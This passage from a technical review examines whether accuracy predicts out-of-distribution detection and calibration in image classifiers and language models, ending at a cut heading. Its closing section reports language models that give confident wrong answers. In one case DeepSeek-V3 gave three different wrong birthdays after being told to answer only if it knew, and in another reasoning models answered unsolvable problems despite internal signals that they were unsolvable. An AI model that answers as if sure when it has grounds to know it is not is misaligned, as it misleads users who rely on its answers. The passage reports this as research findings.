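The original recipe gives an accuracy of 76.19%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point, −0.082 from there upwards, and 0.04 across all the networks. Krumpl and colleagues describe the relationship as a rise followed by a fall, and found the same pattern in all four categories of OOD data.

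Eight of the networks have accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7%, but their AUROCs, averaged over all detectors and datasets, range from 79.0% to 89.7%. That range runs from some of the worst detection in the study to the best.

### What the correlations count

Krumpl and colleagues report p-values far below 0.001 for all three correlations, which could not happen with only one point for each of the 56 networks. With 56 points, a correlation of 0.04 or larger in either direction would arise by chance about three times in four. According to a caption in the study's supplement, the correlations cover every combination of network, detector and OOD category. The 56 networks, 21 detectors and eight datasets give 9,408 values, enough to make even a correlation of 0.04 statistically significant.

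Counting this way overstates the evidence. The 168 values for a single network share the same accuracy and training, so they aren't independent tests of how accuracy relates to detection.

Pooling all 9,408 AUROCs also makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Most of their variation comes from the datasets and detectors, and accuracy can't explain why digits are easier to detect than unfamiliar animals. Differences between the networks' average AUROCs account for only 9.69% of the total variance, so even if accuracy predicted those averages perfectly, the linear correlation across all the values could not exceed about 0.31 in magnitude. A coefficient of −0.082 is therefore compatible with a substantial fall in average AUROC as accuracy rises.

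In the published averages, more accurate networks tend to be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Across the 26 networks that are more accurate than the original, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is about −0.54. The 17 with accuracies below 79% have a mean AUROC of 86.5%, compared with 82.0% for the nine above 79%. The most accurate network, at 80.92%, has an AUROC of only 74.3%. However, the nine networks above 79% all use the packages of improvements, and eight of the packages come from the same software library and share many ingredients, so these networks are not a random sample of accurate ones. They show that detection suffers under some popular ways of reaching 80% accuracy, but another way might not harm it.

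The rise at lower accuracies has a similar weakness. Of the 29 networks below the original's accuracy, 15 came from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. Between the mildest and the most damaging version of this training, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 54.6% and average AUROC from 88.9% to 70.6%. Among the other 14 networks, the rank correlation is only about 0.3, which is weak evidence with so few points. Strong adversarial training clearly damages both accuracy and detection, but this does not show that making an ordinary classifier more accurate would improve its detection.

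The confusion between mistakes and unfamiliar images can't explain much of this rise. Averaged over all 21 detectors, AUROC is about 10 points higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. A 21-point change in accuracy would therefore change the overall AUROC by about 2 points by shifting the proportions of the two groups, but the actual difference is 18. Krumpl and colleagues also found the same rise and fall within each group, so the networks' response to unfamiliar images must be changing too.

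### Detectors that suit some networks and not others

The team used an analysis of variance to divide the total variation in AUROC among the experiment's factors and their combinations.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Network and detector together | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Other combinations | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

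The interaction share measures how far particular pairings of network and detector depart from what the network's average and the detector's average would predict. It is larger than the shares for network alone and detector alone combined. It rose to about a third when the team left out the near-OOD datasets, on which most detectors perform poorly.

A good network and a good detector can therefore work poorly together. ReAct, which limits unusually high activations before computing a score, and SCALE, which rescales activations, are among the best detectors on the original network but lost much of their advantage on the more accurate ones. GRAM averaged only 1.7 points below its result on the original network. SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, but with much more variation, so a developer who can't test the combination might reasonably prefer GRAM. Krumpl and colleagues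 suspect that the specialised detectors work best with ordinary training because researchers developed and tested them on networks trained that way.

Calibration did not predict detection of unfamiliar inputs much better than accuracy did. ECE had a correlation of −0.17 with AUROC across all the networks, and this came almost entirely from the adversarially trained group. This is further evidence that good calibration does not explain good detection.

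### How training for accuracy can harm detection

Krumpl and colleagues propose a mechanism based on regularisation, meaning techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. They examined four networks in detail. MixUp trains on blends of two images, with labels blended to match, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines both with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the network's weights over training.

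The last two columns below give the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A detector performing at chance would also accept 95% of the unfamiliar images, which are nature photographs from iNaturalist.

| Recipe | Accuracy | ECE | Accepted, largest logit | Accepted, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 3.6% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
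| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 41.3% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Detection gets steadily worse as accuracy rises down the table. In the original network, familiar images tend to produce a larger top logit than unfamiliar ones, with a clear margin between the groups. The other training recipes make the features in the last hidden layer smaller and less varied. Under TorchVision 2, the share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times that of the original. The top logits then fall in a narrower range, and the two groups overlap.

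Shrinking the logits can't be the cause by itself, because dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change the order of the images or the share accepted. Familiar images must therefore lose more of their lead than unfamiliar ones do. ReAct degrades most because it depends on a pattern of activations in ordinary networks that gradually disappears under the stronger recipes. Detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, don't depend on that pattern, and they degrade less.

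The TorchVision 2 network must also be strongly underconfident. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, which is 19 points here, so at least 22 of the network's 41 points come from underconfidence. A single temperature could probably correct much of that, but it wouldn't restore the lost margin.

The mechanism is plausible, but the direct evidence for it comes from four networks, and the team didn't test whether reversing the compression restores detection. Also, not every accurate training recipe has this effect. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, reached 77.6% accuracy and had the highest average AUROC of the 56 networks.

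### Why the studies disagree

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the earlier positive results partly to a focus on models of low or moderate accuracy. This fits the work on label noise, where wrong labels lowered accuracy. It may also fit the small-dataset experiments of Vaze and colleagues, which started from a weakly trained network. Stronger augmentation and label smoothing greatly improved detection in those experiments, although similar techniques appear in the training recipes that harmed it on ImageNet. Some regularisation may help a network that generalises badly, while adding more to a good recipe may flatten the differences that detectors rely on. These experiments do not test that explanation directly, because the two teams used different datasets and networks.

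The results seem to depend more on what the researchers held fixed than on the range of accuracies. The range can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy and detection were still positively related in the public ImageNet collections, which contain many models well above 76%. In the ResNet family, where the correlation was almost perfect, the models differ mainly in size. The 56-recipe study kept size and design constant and changed only the training. A larger network, a better teacher model or training on blended images can each raise accuracy, but they can have opposite effects on detection.

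The relationship between accuracy and detection also depends on the detector. Softmax confidence benefits automatically from higher accuracy, and its AUROC rose steeply with accuracy up to the original recipe's level, while KNN's rose only modestly. Above that level, AUROC fell markedly for ReAct and SCALE, negligibly for GRAM, and not at all for one detector based on class probabilities. A study that tested only softmax confidence would miss most of these differences.

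Earlier, in 2024, Wang, together with Vaze and Han from the 2021 study, reported that accuracy and the detection of new classes were negatively correlated on large datasets. Krumpl and colleagues argue that this work missed the positive trend at lower accuracies because it examined a narrow set of models in the context of outlier exposure. Outlier exposure adds extra training images that stand in for unfamiliar inputs. It also gives the network a second objective, so a trade-off found there may not occur in ordinary classifiers.

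It is not yet clear how far the fall extends to other architectures. In an appendix, Krumpl and colleagues tested four ViTs of the same size, all trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. KNN and GRAM again held up, while the detectors that reshape activations got much worse. Four models are too few to establish a trend among ViTs, and the comparison with ResNets changes the architecture along with the accuracy. Still, the results suggest that some ViTs in the larger collections did well partly because of their pretraining or the use of softmax confidence.

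Accuracy is probably a fair guide to which size of a network will detect new classes better, if every size is trained in the same way. It is a poor guide when a developer adopts a new training recipe to gain two or three points of accuracy. The developer would need to test the detector again on the retrained network, even if it worked well on the old one. The recipes studied so far change many settings at once, so their results don't show how much tuning any one setting for accuracy could harm detection.

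## Does choosing hyperparameters by accuracy or loss harm uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs?

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate or the dropout rate. They usually train a network with many combinations of settings and keep the combination that gives the highest accuracy or the lowest loss on validation data. Those data come from the same source as the training data, so this process doesn't test the network on unfamiliar inputs.

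Selection regret measures what the usual choice costs. Let $H$ be the set of configurations that a developer tries, $L(h)$ the validation loss of configuration $h$, and $Q(h)$ its quality on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as its AUROC for detecting them. Then

$$\text{regret} = \max_{h \in H} Q(h) - Q(\hat h), \qquad \hat h = \arg\min_{h \in H} L(h)$$

In this invented example, two developers each try three configurations:

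| Configuration | Validation loss | OOD AUROC, first developer | OOD AUROC, second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Both developers choose configuration 1 and get an AUROC of 0.70. The first has a regret of 0.20 and could have avoided it by testing on unfamiliar inputs before choosing. The second has a regret of only 0.01, because none of the other configurations does much better. A better selection rule wouldn't help the second developer, who needs a different kind of model.

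Selecting hyperparameters by accuracy or loss harms uncertainty only in the first case, and even there accuracy and OOD quality need not conflict. If they are unrelated, choosing by accuracy is equivalent to picking a configuration at random, and the expected regret is the gap in OOD quality between the best configuration and the average one. If they did conflict, the chosen configuration would be worse than average.

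Regret should be calculated only over configurations with acceptable accuracy, because one that classifies badly isn't a real alternative. Chance also inflates regret, since the best measured score in a large grid is partly luck. If 81 configurations all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.01, the highest measured value would be about 0.824. Measuring the top-scoring configuration again on fresh OOD data would remove this error.

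### Why ReLU networks grow certain far from the data

For one common kind of network, there is a mathematical reason to expect poor configurations throughout the grid. A ReLU unit passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any particular input, some units are therefore on and the others are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula with a constant:

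$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The on/off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Someone moving away from the training data in a straight line crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region forever. From there on, the gap between two logits is a straight-line function of the distance $r$, and with two classes the confidence is

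$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(sr+c)}}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the gap and $c$ is a constant. If $s$ is positive, $p$ approaches 1 as $r$ grows, and if $s$ is negative, the other class gets all the probability. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, credit Hein and colleagues (2019) with the theoretical explanation of this behaviour.

In the table, $c$ is zero. Shrinking the weights in each of four layers by 10% reduces a slope of 0.05 to roughly 0.033, ignoring the added constants. Applying a temperature of 10 instead reduces it to 0.005.

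| Slope | Confidence at distance 30 | At distance 100 | At distance 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.818 | 0.993 | virtually 1 |
| 0.033 | 0.728 | 0.964 | virtually 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.537 | 0.622 | 0.993 |

Weight decay and temperature can therefore change how soon the network becomes certain, but they can't prevent it from becoming certain. Only a slope of exactly zero would do that, for example in a direction that runs along the boundary between the classes.

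An ensemble of ReLU networks has the same problem. Far from the data, each member is almost certain of one class. If all five members predict the same class, its average probability is close to 1, and both the spread and the mutual information are close to zero. If one member predicts a different class, the average is 0.8 and all the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement. But members trained on the same data often extrapolate the same trend and therefore agree. Ulmer and Cinà prove a related result for ensembles and for variational Bayesian methods, which approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. If every logit depends on every feature, the usual uncertainty scores settle at a fixed level as one input feature goes to an extreme, so they can't keep rising as the input becomes more unusual.

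The argument concerns inputs that can move arbitrarily far away, such as laboratory measurements or prices. Images can't move arbitrarily far because their pixel values have a limited range. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, two 28 × 28 images can be at most 28 units apart. The outcome for images therefore depends on how steep the slopes are within that range, which training may well affect.

### Two clusters and two digits

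*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods on a very easy problem, with 200 points drawn from each of two well-separated clusters centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). A Gaussian process gave high uncertainty everywhere far from both clusters. Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network gave high uncertainty only near the boundary between the classes, and low uncertainty across large areas with no data.

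They also tuned the dropout network, trying different dropout rates, amounts of regularisation and activation functions, up to 10,000 units, and up to four hidden layers. They report that nothing changed their main observations. The paper doesn't give results for individual settings, so we can't calculate the regret. But if all these networks were confident in the empty areas, choosing between them by accuracy did no harm.

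The team then trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST collection, and every method was more than 99.9% accurate. To create unfamiliar images, they took a zero $x^0$ and a one $x^1$ and moved along the line through them:

$$x(t) = t\,x^1 + (1-t)\,x^0, \qquad -1 \le t \le 2$$

The image is a blend of the two digits between $t=0$ and $t=1$, and exaggerates their differences outside that range. All the methods gave uncertain predictions for an even blend, but only the Gaussian process also did so for the exaggerated images.

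Linear logits can explain this too. Suppose the logit gap changes linearly along the line, from −6 at the zero to +6 at the one. It is then 0 for the even blend and +18 at $t=2$, so the network is more confident about the distorted image than about the real digit.

Monte Carlo dropout did give higher uncertainty on other unfamiliar images. When the same kind of network was tested on the digits 2 to 9, which were absent from its training data, its average entropy ranged from 0.33 for twos to 0.50 for fives, compared with 0.04 for zeros and 0.02 for ones. The maximum with two classes is 0.69. The new digits presumably fall between the two known classes in the network's representation, where the logit gap is small. A developer could therefore conclude that dropout works or that it fails, depending on whether they tested only new digits or only exaggerated ones.

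Liu and colleagues trained one of their Bayesian networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that should approximate the posterior more accurately than dropout. That network was also confident about the exaggerated digits, so dropout's crude approximation isn't the only cause of the failure. However, they tested only one prior for that network, and another might have given a different result.

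The Gaussian process has a better default for unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues prove that its probability approaches one half when a test input has little similarity to any training input, as measured by the kernel. On MNIST, however, the process took 20 features from a trained network as its input, so it would also have been confident about an unfamiliar image if the network had given that image features like those of a real digit.

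### A grid search with known probabilities

Grefsrud and colleagues examined the effect of hyperparameters more systematically. In their two main synthetic datasets, the classes are equally common and their distances from the centre follow different gamma distributions. In dataset A, the distributions have shapes 5 and 3 and scales 2 and 6. In dataset B, both have shape 3, and the scales are 2 and 4. Dividing one density by the other gives the true log odds of the more widely spread class at distance $r$:

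$$\text{A: } \frac{r}{3} - 2\ln r + 0.58 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{r}{4} - 2.08$$

The formula for B is a straight line in $r$, which is what a ReLU network produces far from its data. This probably explains why the networks' predictions almost matched the true probabilities in the outer part of dataset B. The formula for A approaches a straight line only at large distances, and the networks made errors in the outer part of that dataset. At distances of 80 or more, the true probability is almost 1 in both datasets, so the networks' near-certainty there was correct, although no training examples supported it.

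One of the study's two ensembles had 20 ordinary networks. The other used "conflictual loss", which biases half of the members towards each class so that they disagree where there is little data. The non-neural methods were the Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models inputs and labels together, so it also estimates how common each kind of input is. The training sets had between 250 and 10,000 points. Each of the two far-away test sets had 130 points placed along five directions.

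More training data lowered the average uncertainty on the familiar test set, or left it unchanged, for every method except the evidential network, whose uncertainty rose. On the far-away points, the near-zero uncertainty of most neural methods didn't change with the amount of training data. All the methods' uncertainties roughly followed the rule

$$\text{uncertainty} \propto \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

so a network that gave a probability near 1 almost automatically reported no uncertainty about it. One ordinary ensemble was an exception. With 5,000 training points from dataset A, its members diverged far from the data, and its uncertainty was high but extremely noisy. The mixture reported high uncertainty far away, but its probabilities drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training set grew, which the team suspects is a numerical fault.

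Grefsrud and colleagues note that their selection procedure favours networks that are well calibrated overall and ignores out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. To check whether this procedure had caused the poor results, they trained networks across a grid with three values for each setting, which gives 81 combinations for a method with one setting of its own. For each combination, they recorded validation accuracy, calibration, and the average prediction and uncertainty at distances of 700 to 1,000.

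| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | Strong; small networks needed a high rate and large ones a low rate |
| Weight decay | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | No major effect |
| Hidden layers × units in each | 1 × 20, 3 × 200, 8 × 2,000 | The middle size was the most reliable |
| Dropout rate | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Little, except that higher rates made the smallest networks less accurate |
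| Bias in conflictual loss | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | Some combinations sporadically gave high uncertainty far away |
| Penalty in the evidential loss | Three values | Uncertainty far away was near zero in most cases |

Some hyperparameter combinations gave less extreme probabilities and more uncertainty far from the familiar data. But the networks trained with them tended to fit that data badly, and their uncertainty varied greatly between runs. The best possible validation accuracy was about 73.8%, and the team regards any network below 70% as very poorly fitted.

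This result supports the view that the grid contained no good settings. Choosing by validation loss had some regret across all the networks, since a few of the rejected ones were less certain far from the data. But among the networks that had learned the task, there was little or nothing better to choose. Those less certain networks may not have been useful for detecting unfamiliar points either. A network that has learned nothing might give about 50% for every input, which looks ideal far from the data but is equally uncertain about familiar points. The study can't give an exact regret in AUROC because the team averaged the uncertainty on far-away points and didn't measure how well it separated them from familiar ones.

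### Settings that accuracy can't choose between

The team also tried networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 or 1 for extreme inputs. Once every hidden unit has levelled off, the logits stop growing, so the network's confidence no longer has to approach 1. Far from the data, the tanh networks' probabilities settled at around 0.8.

Some of these networks had higher uncertainty far from the training data without losing accuracy. With at least 1,000 training points from dataset B, the uncertainty of both ensembles rose strongly with distance. In dataset A, neither ensemble's uncertainty clearly rose. The evidential network's uncertainty did rise there, but it varied greatly with direction. Monte Carlo dropout showed no clear rise in either dataset, which fits Liu and colleagues' report that changing the activation function didn't help it.

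For the ensembles on dataset B, accuracy would have given a developer no reason to prefer tanh to ReLU, even though the two behaved very differently far from the data. A developer selecting by accuracy could therefore have ended up with ReLU, the worse choice for uncertainty, even though accuracy did not favor it. Tanh was only modestly better, since its ensembles never gave a probability of 0.5 and were much less uncertain on the nearer OOD points than the Gaussian process or the mixture.

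The team's dataset with two identical classes is an extreme case, because every classifier has an expected accuracy of 50% on it. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish between configurations, even though the settings of the ensembles and the dropout network greatly affected their probabilities far from the data. In that region, the evidential network correctly gave 0.5 when its penalty was small enough, but with almost no uncertainty about that figure. Only the mixture gave 0.5 with high uncertainty. Its standard deviation was close to 0.29, the value implied by a uniform prior over the probability when there are no data.

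The strength of a prior is another setting that familiar data can't determine well. Suppose a method adds $\alpha$ imaginary observations of each class to the real ones. If $s$ of $N$ real observations belong to the first class, the estimated probability of that class is

$$\frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}$$

Grefsrud and colleagues use this formula to explain why good calibration on familiar data conflicts with cautious predictions on unfamiliar data. The estimate is unbiased only if $\alpha$ is zero, but then a single observation produces complete certainty.

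| Imaginary observations per class | Estimate after 800 of 1,000 | Estimate after 1 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.799 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.524 |

Suppose the true probability in the region with 1,000 observations is 0.8. Using ten imaginary observations instead of none raises the expected loss there by only about 0.0001. Even with 10,000 test cases, the standard error of that difference is about 0.00015, so a developer can't reliably detect it. Accuracy doesn't change. Where there is only one observation, the same change turns a completely certain prediction into a nearly even one. Familiar test data contain few cases from such regions, so validation loss is little help in choosing the number of imaginary observations. In the grid search, calibration on familiar data was best with the smallest bias in the conflictual loss, which works somewhat like a weak prior.

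Fitting a Gaussian process's prior to familiar data can make its uncertainty much too low on unfamiliar inputs. Far from the data, its uncertainty depends on the prior's output variance, which the software fits to the training set. In dataset A, the fitted variance fell from 1.97 with 250 training points to 1.09 with 10,000, and the uncertainty far from the data fell with it. When the two classes were identical, a flat function fitted the data best, and the variance quickly approached zero as the training set grew. The process then predicted about 50% everywhere with almost no uncertainty, even where it had no data. A larger fixed variance would have avoided this. The software fits the variance using training data rather than held-out loss, but the held-out data also has no points in the empty regions.

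The grid search tried only three values per setting, used only two-dimensional inputs, and left out several well-known methods, such as the Laplace approximation. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising, suggest that the networks might do better on bounded or discrete data, and recommend that scientists build synthetic data resembling their own. The ReLU derivation gives a reason to expect the same behaviour in other problems with unbounded inputs, but it doesn't cover tanh networks or photographs.

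### Temperature, early stopping and softened labels

The choice of metric matters when tuning temperature. Take the network with a slope of 0.05 and suppose its confidence of 0.818 at distance 30 is correct. A temperature of 10 lowers that confidence to 0.537 and raises the expected loss there from 0.475 to 0.648. Selecting by loss would therefore reject this temperature, although it lowers the confidence at distance 100 from 0.993 to 0.622. Selecting by accuracy would give no reason to prefer either temperature, because accuracy is the same for both. With two classes, temperature also leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so the regret in AUROC is zero, even though there can be regret in other measures of OOD quality.

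The number of training epochs is also a hyperparameter. Late in training, the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' ResNet improved while its loss got worse. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, report a similar pattern in newer image classifiers and in language models. As they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model, on multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.8% to 6.3%.

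Stopping training too early can hurt both accuracy and calibration. Of three checkpoints from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the earliest, from epoch 40, had the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE. ECE was lowest at epoch 60, and accuracy was highest at epoch 200. The first learning-rate cut also came at epoch 60, so this result doesn't show whether the best stopping point depends on the amount of training or on the schedule.

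Xie and colleagues' method, EUA-Cal, restarts training and penalises the new network for departing from what an early checkpoint learned. They compared using an early checkpoint with using a later one that had higher validation accuracy, and kept the rest of the method the same.

| Dataset | Accuracy, early checkpoint | Accuracy, late checkpoint | ECE, early checkpoint | ECE, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
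| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 94.8% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 78.1% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 65.3% | 66.2% | 1.4% | 3.6% |

Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset and multiplied ECE by about 2.6 to 5. This is good evidence that selecting by accuracy can harm calibration, but these figures are for familiar images.

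The same paper gives results for a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing (a factor of 0.05) or mild mixup, both of which soften the training labels.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain training | Label smoothing | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.6% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| | ECE | 3.4% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 76.8% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| | ECE | 9.2% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy | 64.5% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
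| | ECE | 5.5% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

The most accurate of these three networks has the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, the middle ECE on CIFAR-100 and the highest on Tiny-ImageNet. The accuracy differences on Tiny-ImageNet are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the choice there would depend partly on chance. None of these figures covers unfamiliar inputs. In the 56-recipe study, a mixup recipe raised accuracy on ImageNet but nearly doubled the share of unfamiliar images that one detector accepted. Choosing that recipe over plain training for its accuracy would therefore have made that detector worse at rejecting unfamiliar images.

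### Better calibration with worse detection

Xie and colleagues' results can be used to check whether choosing for calibration instead of accuracy avoids the problem. They measured OOD detection for plain training, four earlier calibration methods and their own method. They trained the networks on Tiny-ImageNet and took the unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
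|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.5% | 5.5% | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| MbLS | 64.4% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| BalCAL | 65.3% | 1.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| PLP | 60.9% | 2.1% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| MaC-Cal | 61.3% | 1.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| EUA-Cal | 65.3% | 1.4% | 86.5% | 84.8% |

All four earlier methods greatly improved calibration but made detection worse. PLP and MaC-Cal also lost more than three points of accuracy, which might explain part of their decline in detection. MbLS, which limits how far apart the logits can be, had practically the same accuracy as plain training, but its AUROC was about 3.4 points lower.

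If a developer in 2025 had chosen among plain training, MbLS, BalCAL and PLP by ECE, they would have picked MbLS, with a regret of about 3.4 points on both sets of unfamiliar images. If they had chosen by accuracy, they would have picked BalCAL, with a regret of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. With EUA-Cal also available, they would have picked the best detector under either rule, with zero regret. Regret depends on the candidates, so zero regret for one set of them doesn't show that a selection rule is safe.

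These numbers need some caution. The paper gives no margins of error for AUROC and doesn't state which network it used for the detection tests, while the accuracy and ECE figures are for a ResNet-50. EUA-Cal is also the researchers' own method. The trade-off wasn't general either, since the four earlier methods changed AUROC by between −1.0 and +1.2 points when the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 instead.

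*VOLTA*, a preprint by Ray and Srivastava (2026), gives a weaker hint that a model can have low ECE without good OOD detection. Their method had an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 4.4% or more for the ten alternatives they tested, but its OOD AUROC was a moderate 0.802. Its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.4%, well below that of Xie and colleagues' networks, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

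Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty for calibration error, varied the penalty's weight, and used Tiny-ImageNet as the unfamiliar data. The penalty lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 20% for an ordinary network and by half for a Bayesian one. As the weight increased, ECE continued to fall and accuracy gradually declined, but detection of unfamiliar images did not reliably improve. This mismatch between calibration and detection was most noticeable in the Bayesian network.

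Huang then added a different term to the loss that rewards even probabilities on a separate set of unlabelled images, some of them unfamiliar. This made detection much better for both kinds of network, but accuracy on familiar images tended to fall as the term's weight increased. Unlike in the ReLU grid, good settings existed here, but a developer who chose the weight by validation accuracy, as is usual, would tend to set it near zero and lose most of the benefit.

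Combining both terms didn't remove the conflict. At the same level of detection, the Bayesian network with the calibration penalty was better calibrated but less accurate than the one without it. Huang worked around this by training a small second network to reject inputs on which the confidence was likely to be wrong. With that network, the combined method did better than the version without the calibration penalty on accuracy, calibration and detection, but only when it answered fewer than about half of the familiar inputs.

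## Do accuracy benchmarks validate the uncertainty of language models?

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so it always answers unless someone adds a confidence threshold, whereas a language model can write "I don't know." Developers compare language models mainly on benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks report only accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Language models provide several kinds of uncertainty estimates, and whether high accuracy is evidence of good estimates depends partly on the kind.

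### What counts as an uncertainty estimate

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter works like a classifier's softmax confidence. The probability of a written answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so a low probability may only mean that the answer is long.

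Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities.

A user can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered all three times they asked, giving a different wrong date each time. Anyone comparing the answers would have known to distrust them.

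Abstaining, or declining to answer, is the crudest estimate of uncertainty because it has only two values. It amounts to selective prediction with a threshold set during training.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model's chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

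They propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and abstaining still earns 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, then

$$\text{expected score of answering} = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text puts this penalty at 2, but its formula gives 3.) Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

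| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | −60 |
| H | 58 | 7 | 35 | 58% | 37 |

Suppose H is the same as G except that it abstains on 35 questions. G answered two of those correctly and 33 incorrectly, a success rate of about 6%. H scores higher than G whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2/33 of a point, or about 0.06. Accuracy ranks G first because it doesn't penalize wrong answers.

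Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the confidence threshold $t$ in their instructions. If the penalty for wrong answers is unstated, the best model depends on the size of that penalty. Stating it makes one policy best at every threshold, which is to abstain whenever the chance of being right is below $t$. A proper scoring rule applied to stated probabilities would reward the same honesty without a threshold.

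The argument applies most directly to abstention. A model that always guesses could still report a calibrated confidence of 6% for its worst guesses, and doing so would not change its accuracy score. The argument also identifies an incentive but does not measure how strongly developers respond to it.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text by minimising log loss. They then post-train it, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so in this comparison, which Kalai and colleagues reprint.

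One proposed explanation for the good calibration is that training minimises the loss. If multiplying all the probabilities above some cut-off by a constant would bring them closer to the real frequencies, it would also lower the loss, so training should already have made that change. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward instead, so it has no such incentive to correct the probabilities. The comparison covers one old model and one type of question, so it is weak evidence about current models.

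A well-calibrated pretrained model can still produce falsehoods. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but a date it generates will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the text won't show how uncertain the model was.

### Questions without a right answer

Accuracy benchmarks mostly leave out questions that nobody can answer, much as a classifier's ordinary test set leaves out new classes. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. They tested 20 language models and found that making models larger did little to help them abstain.

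In a June 2025 study, training models to reason, by writing out long working before answering, made their abstention 24% worse on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects this training covers. Newer reasoning models may do better, but the finding is direct evidence that training meant to improve problem-solving can harm one kind of uncertainty estimate.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the reasoning models it studied often failed to abstain on unsolvable problems, even though their internal signals distinguished these problems from solvable ones. This suggests that the models had the information needed to abstain.

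### How sure models claim to be

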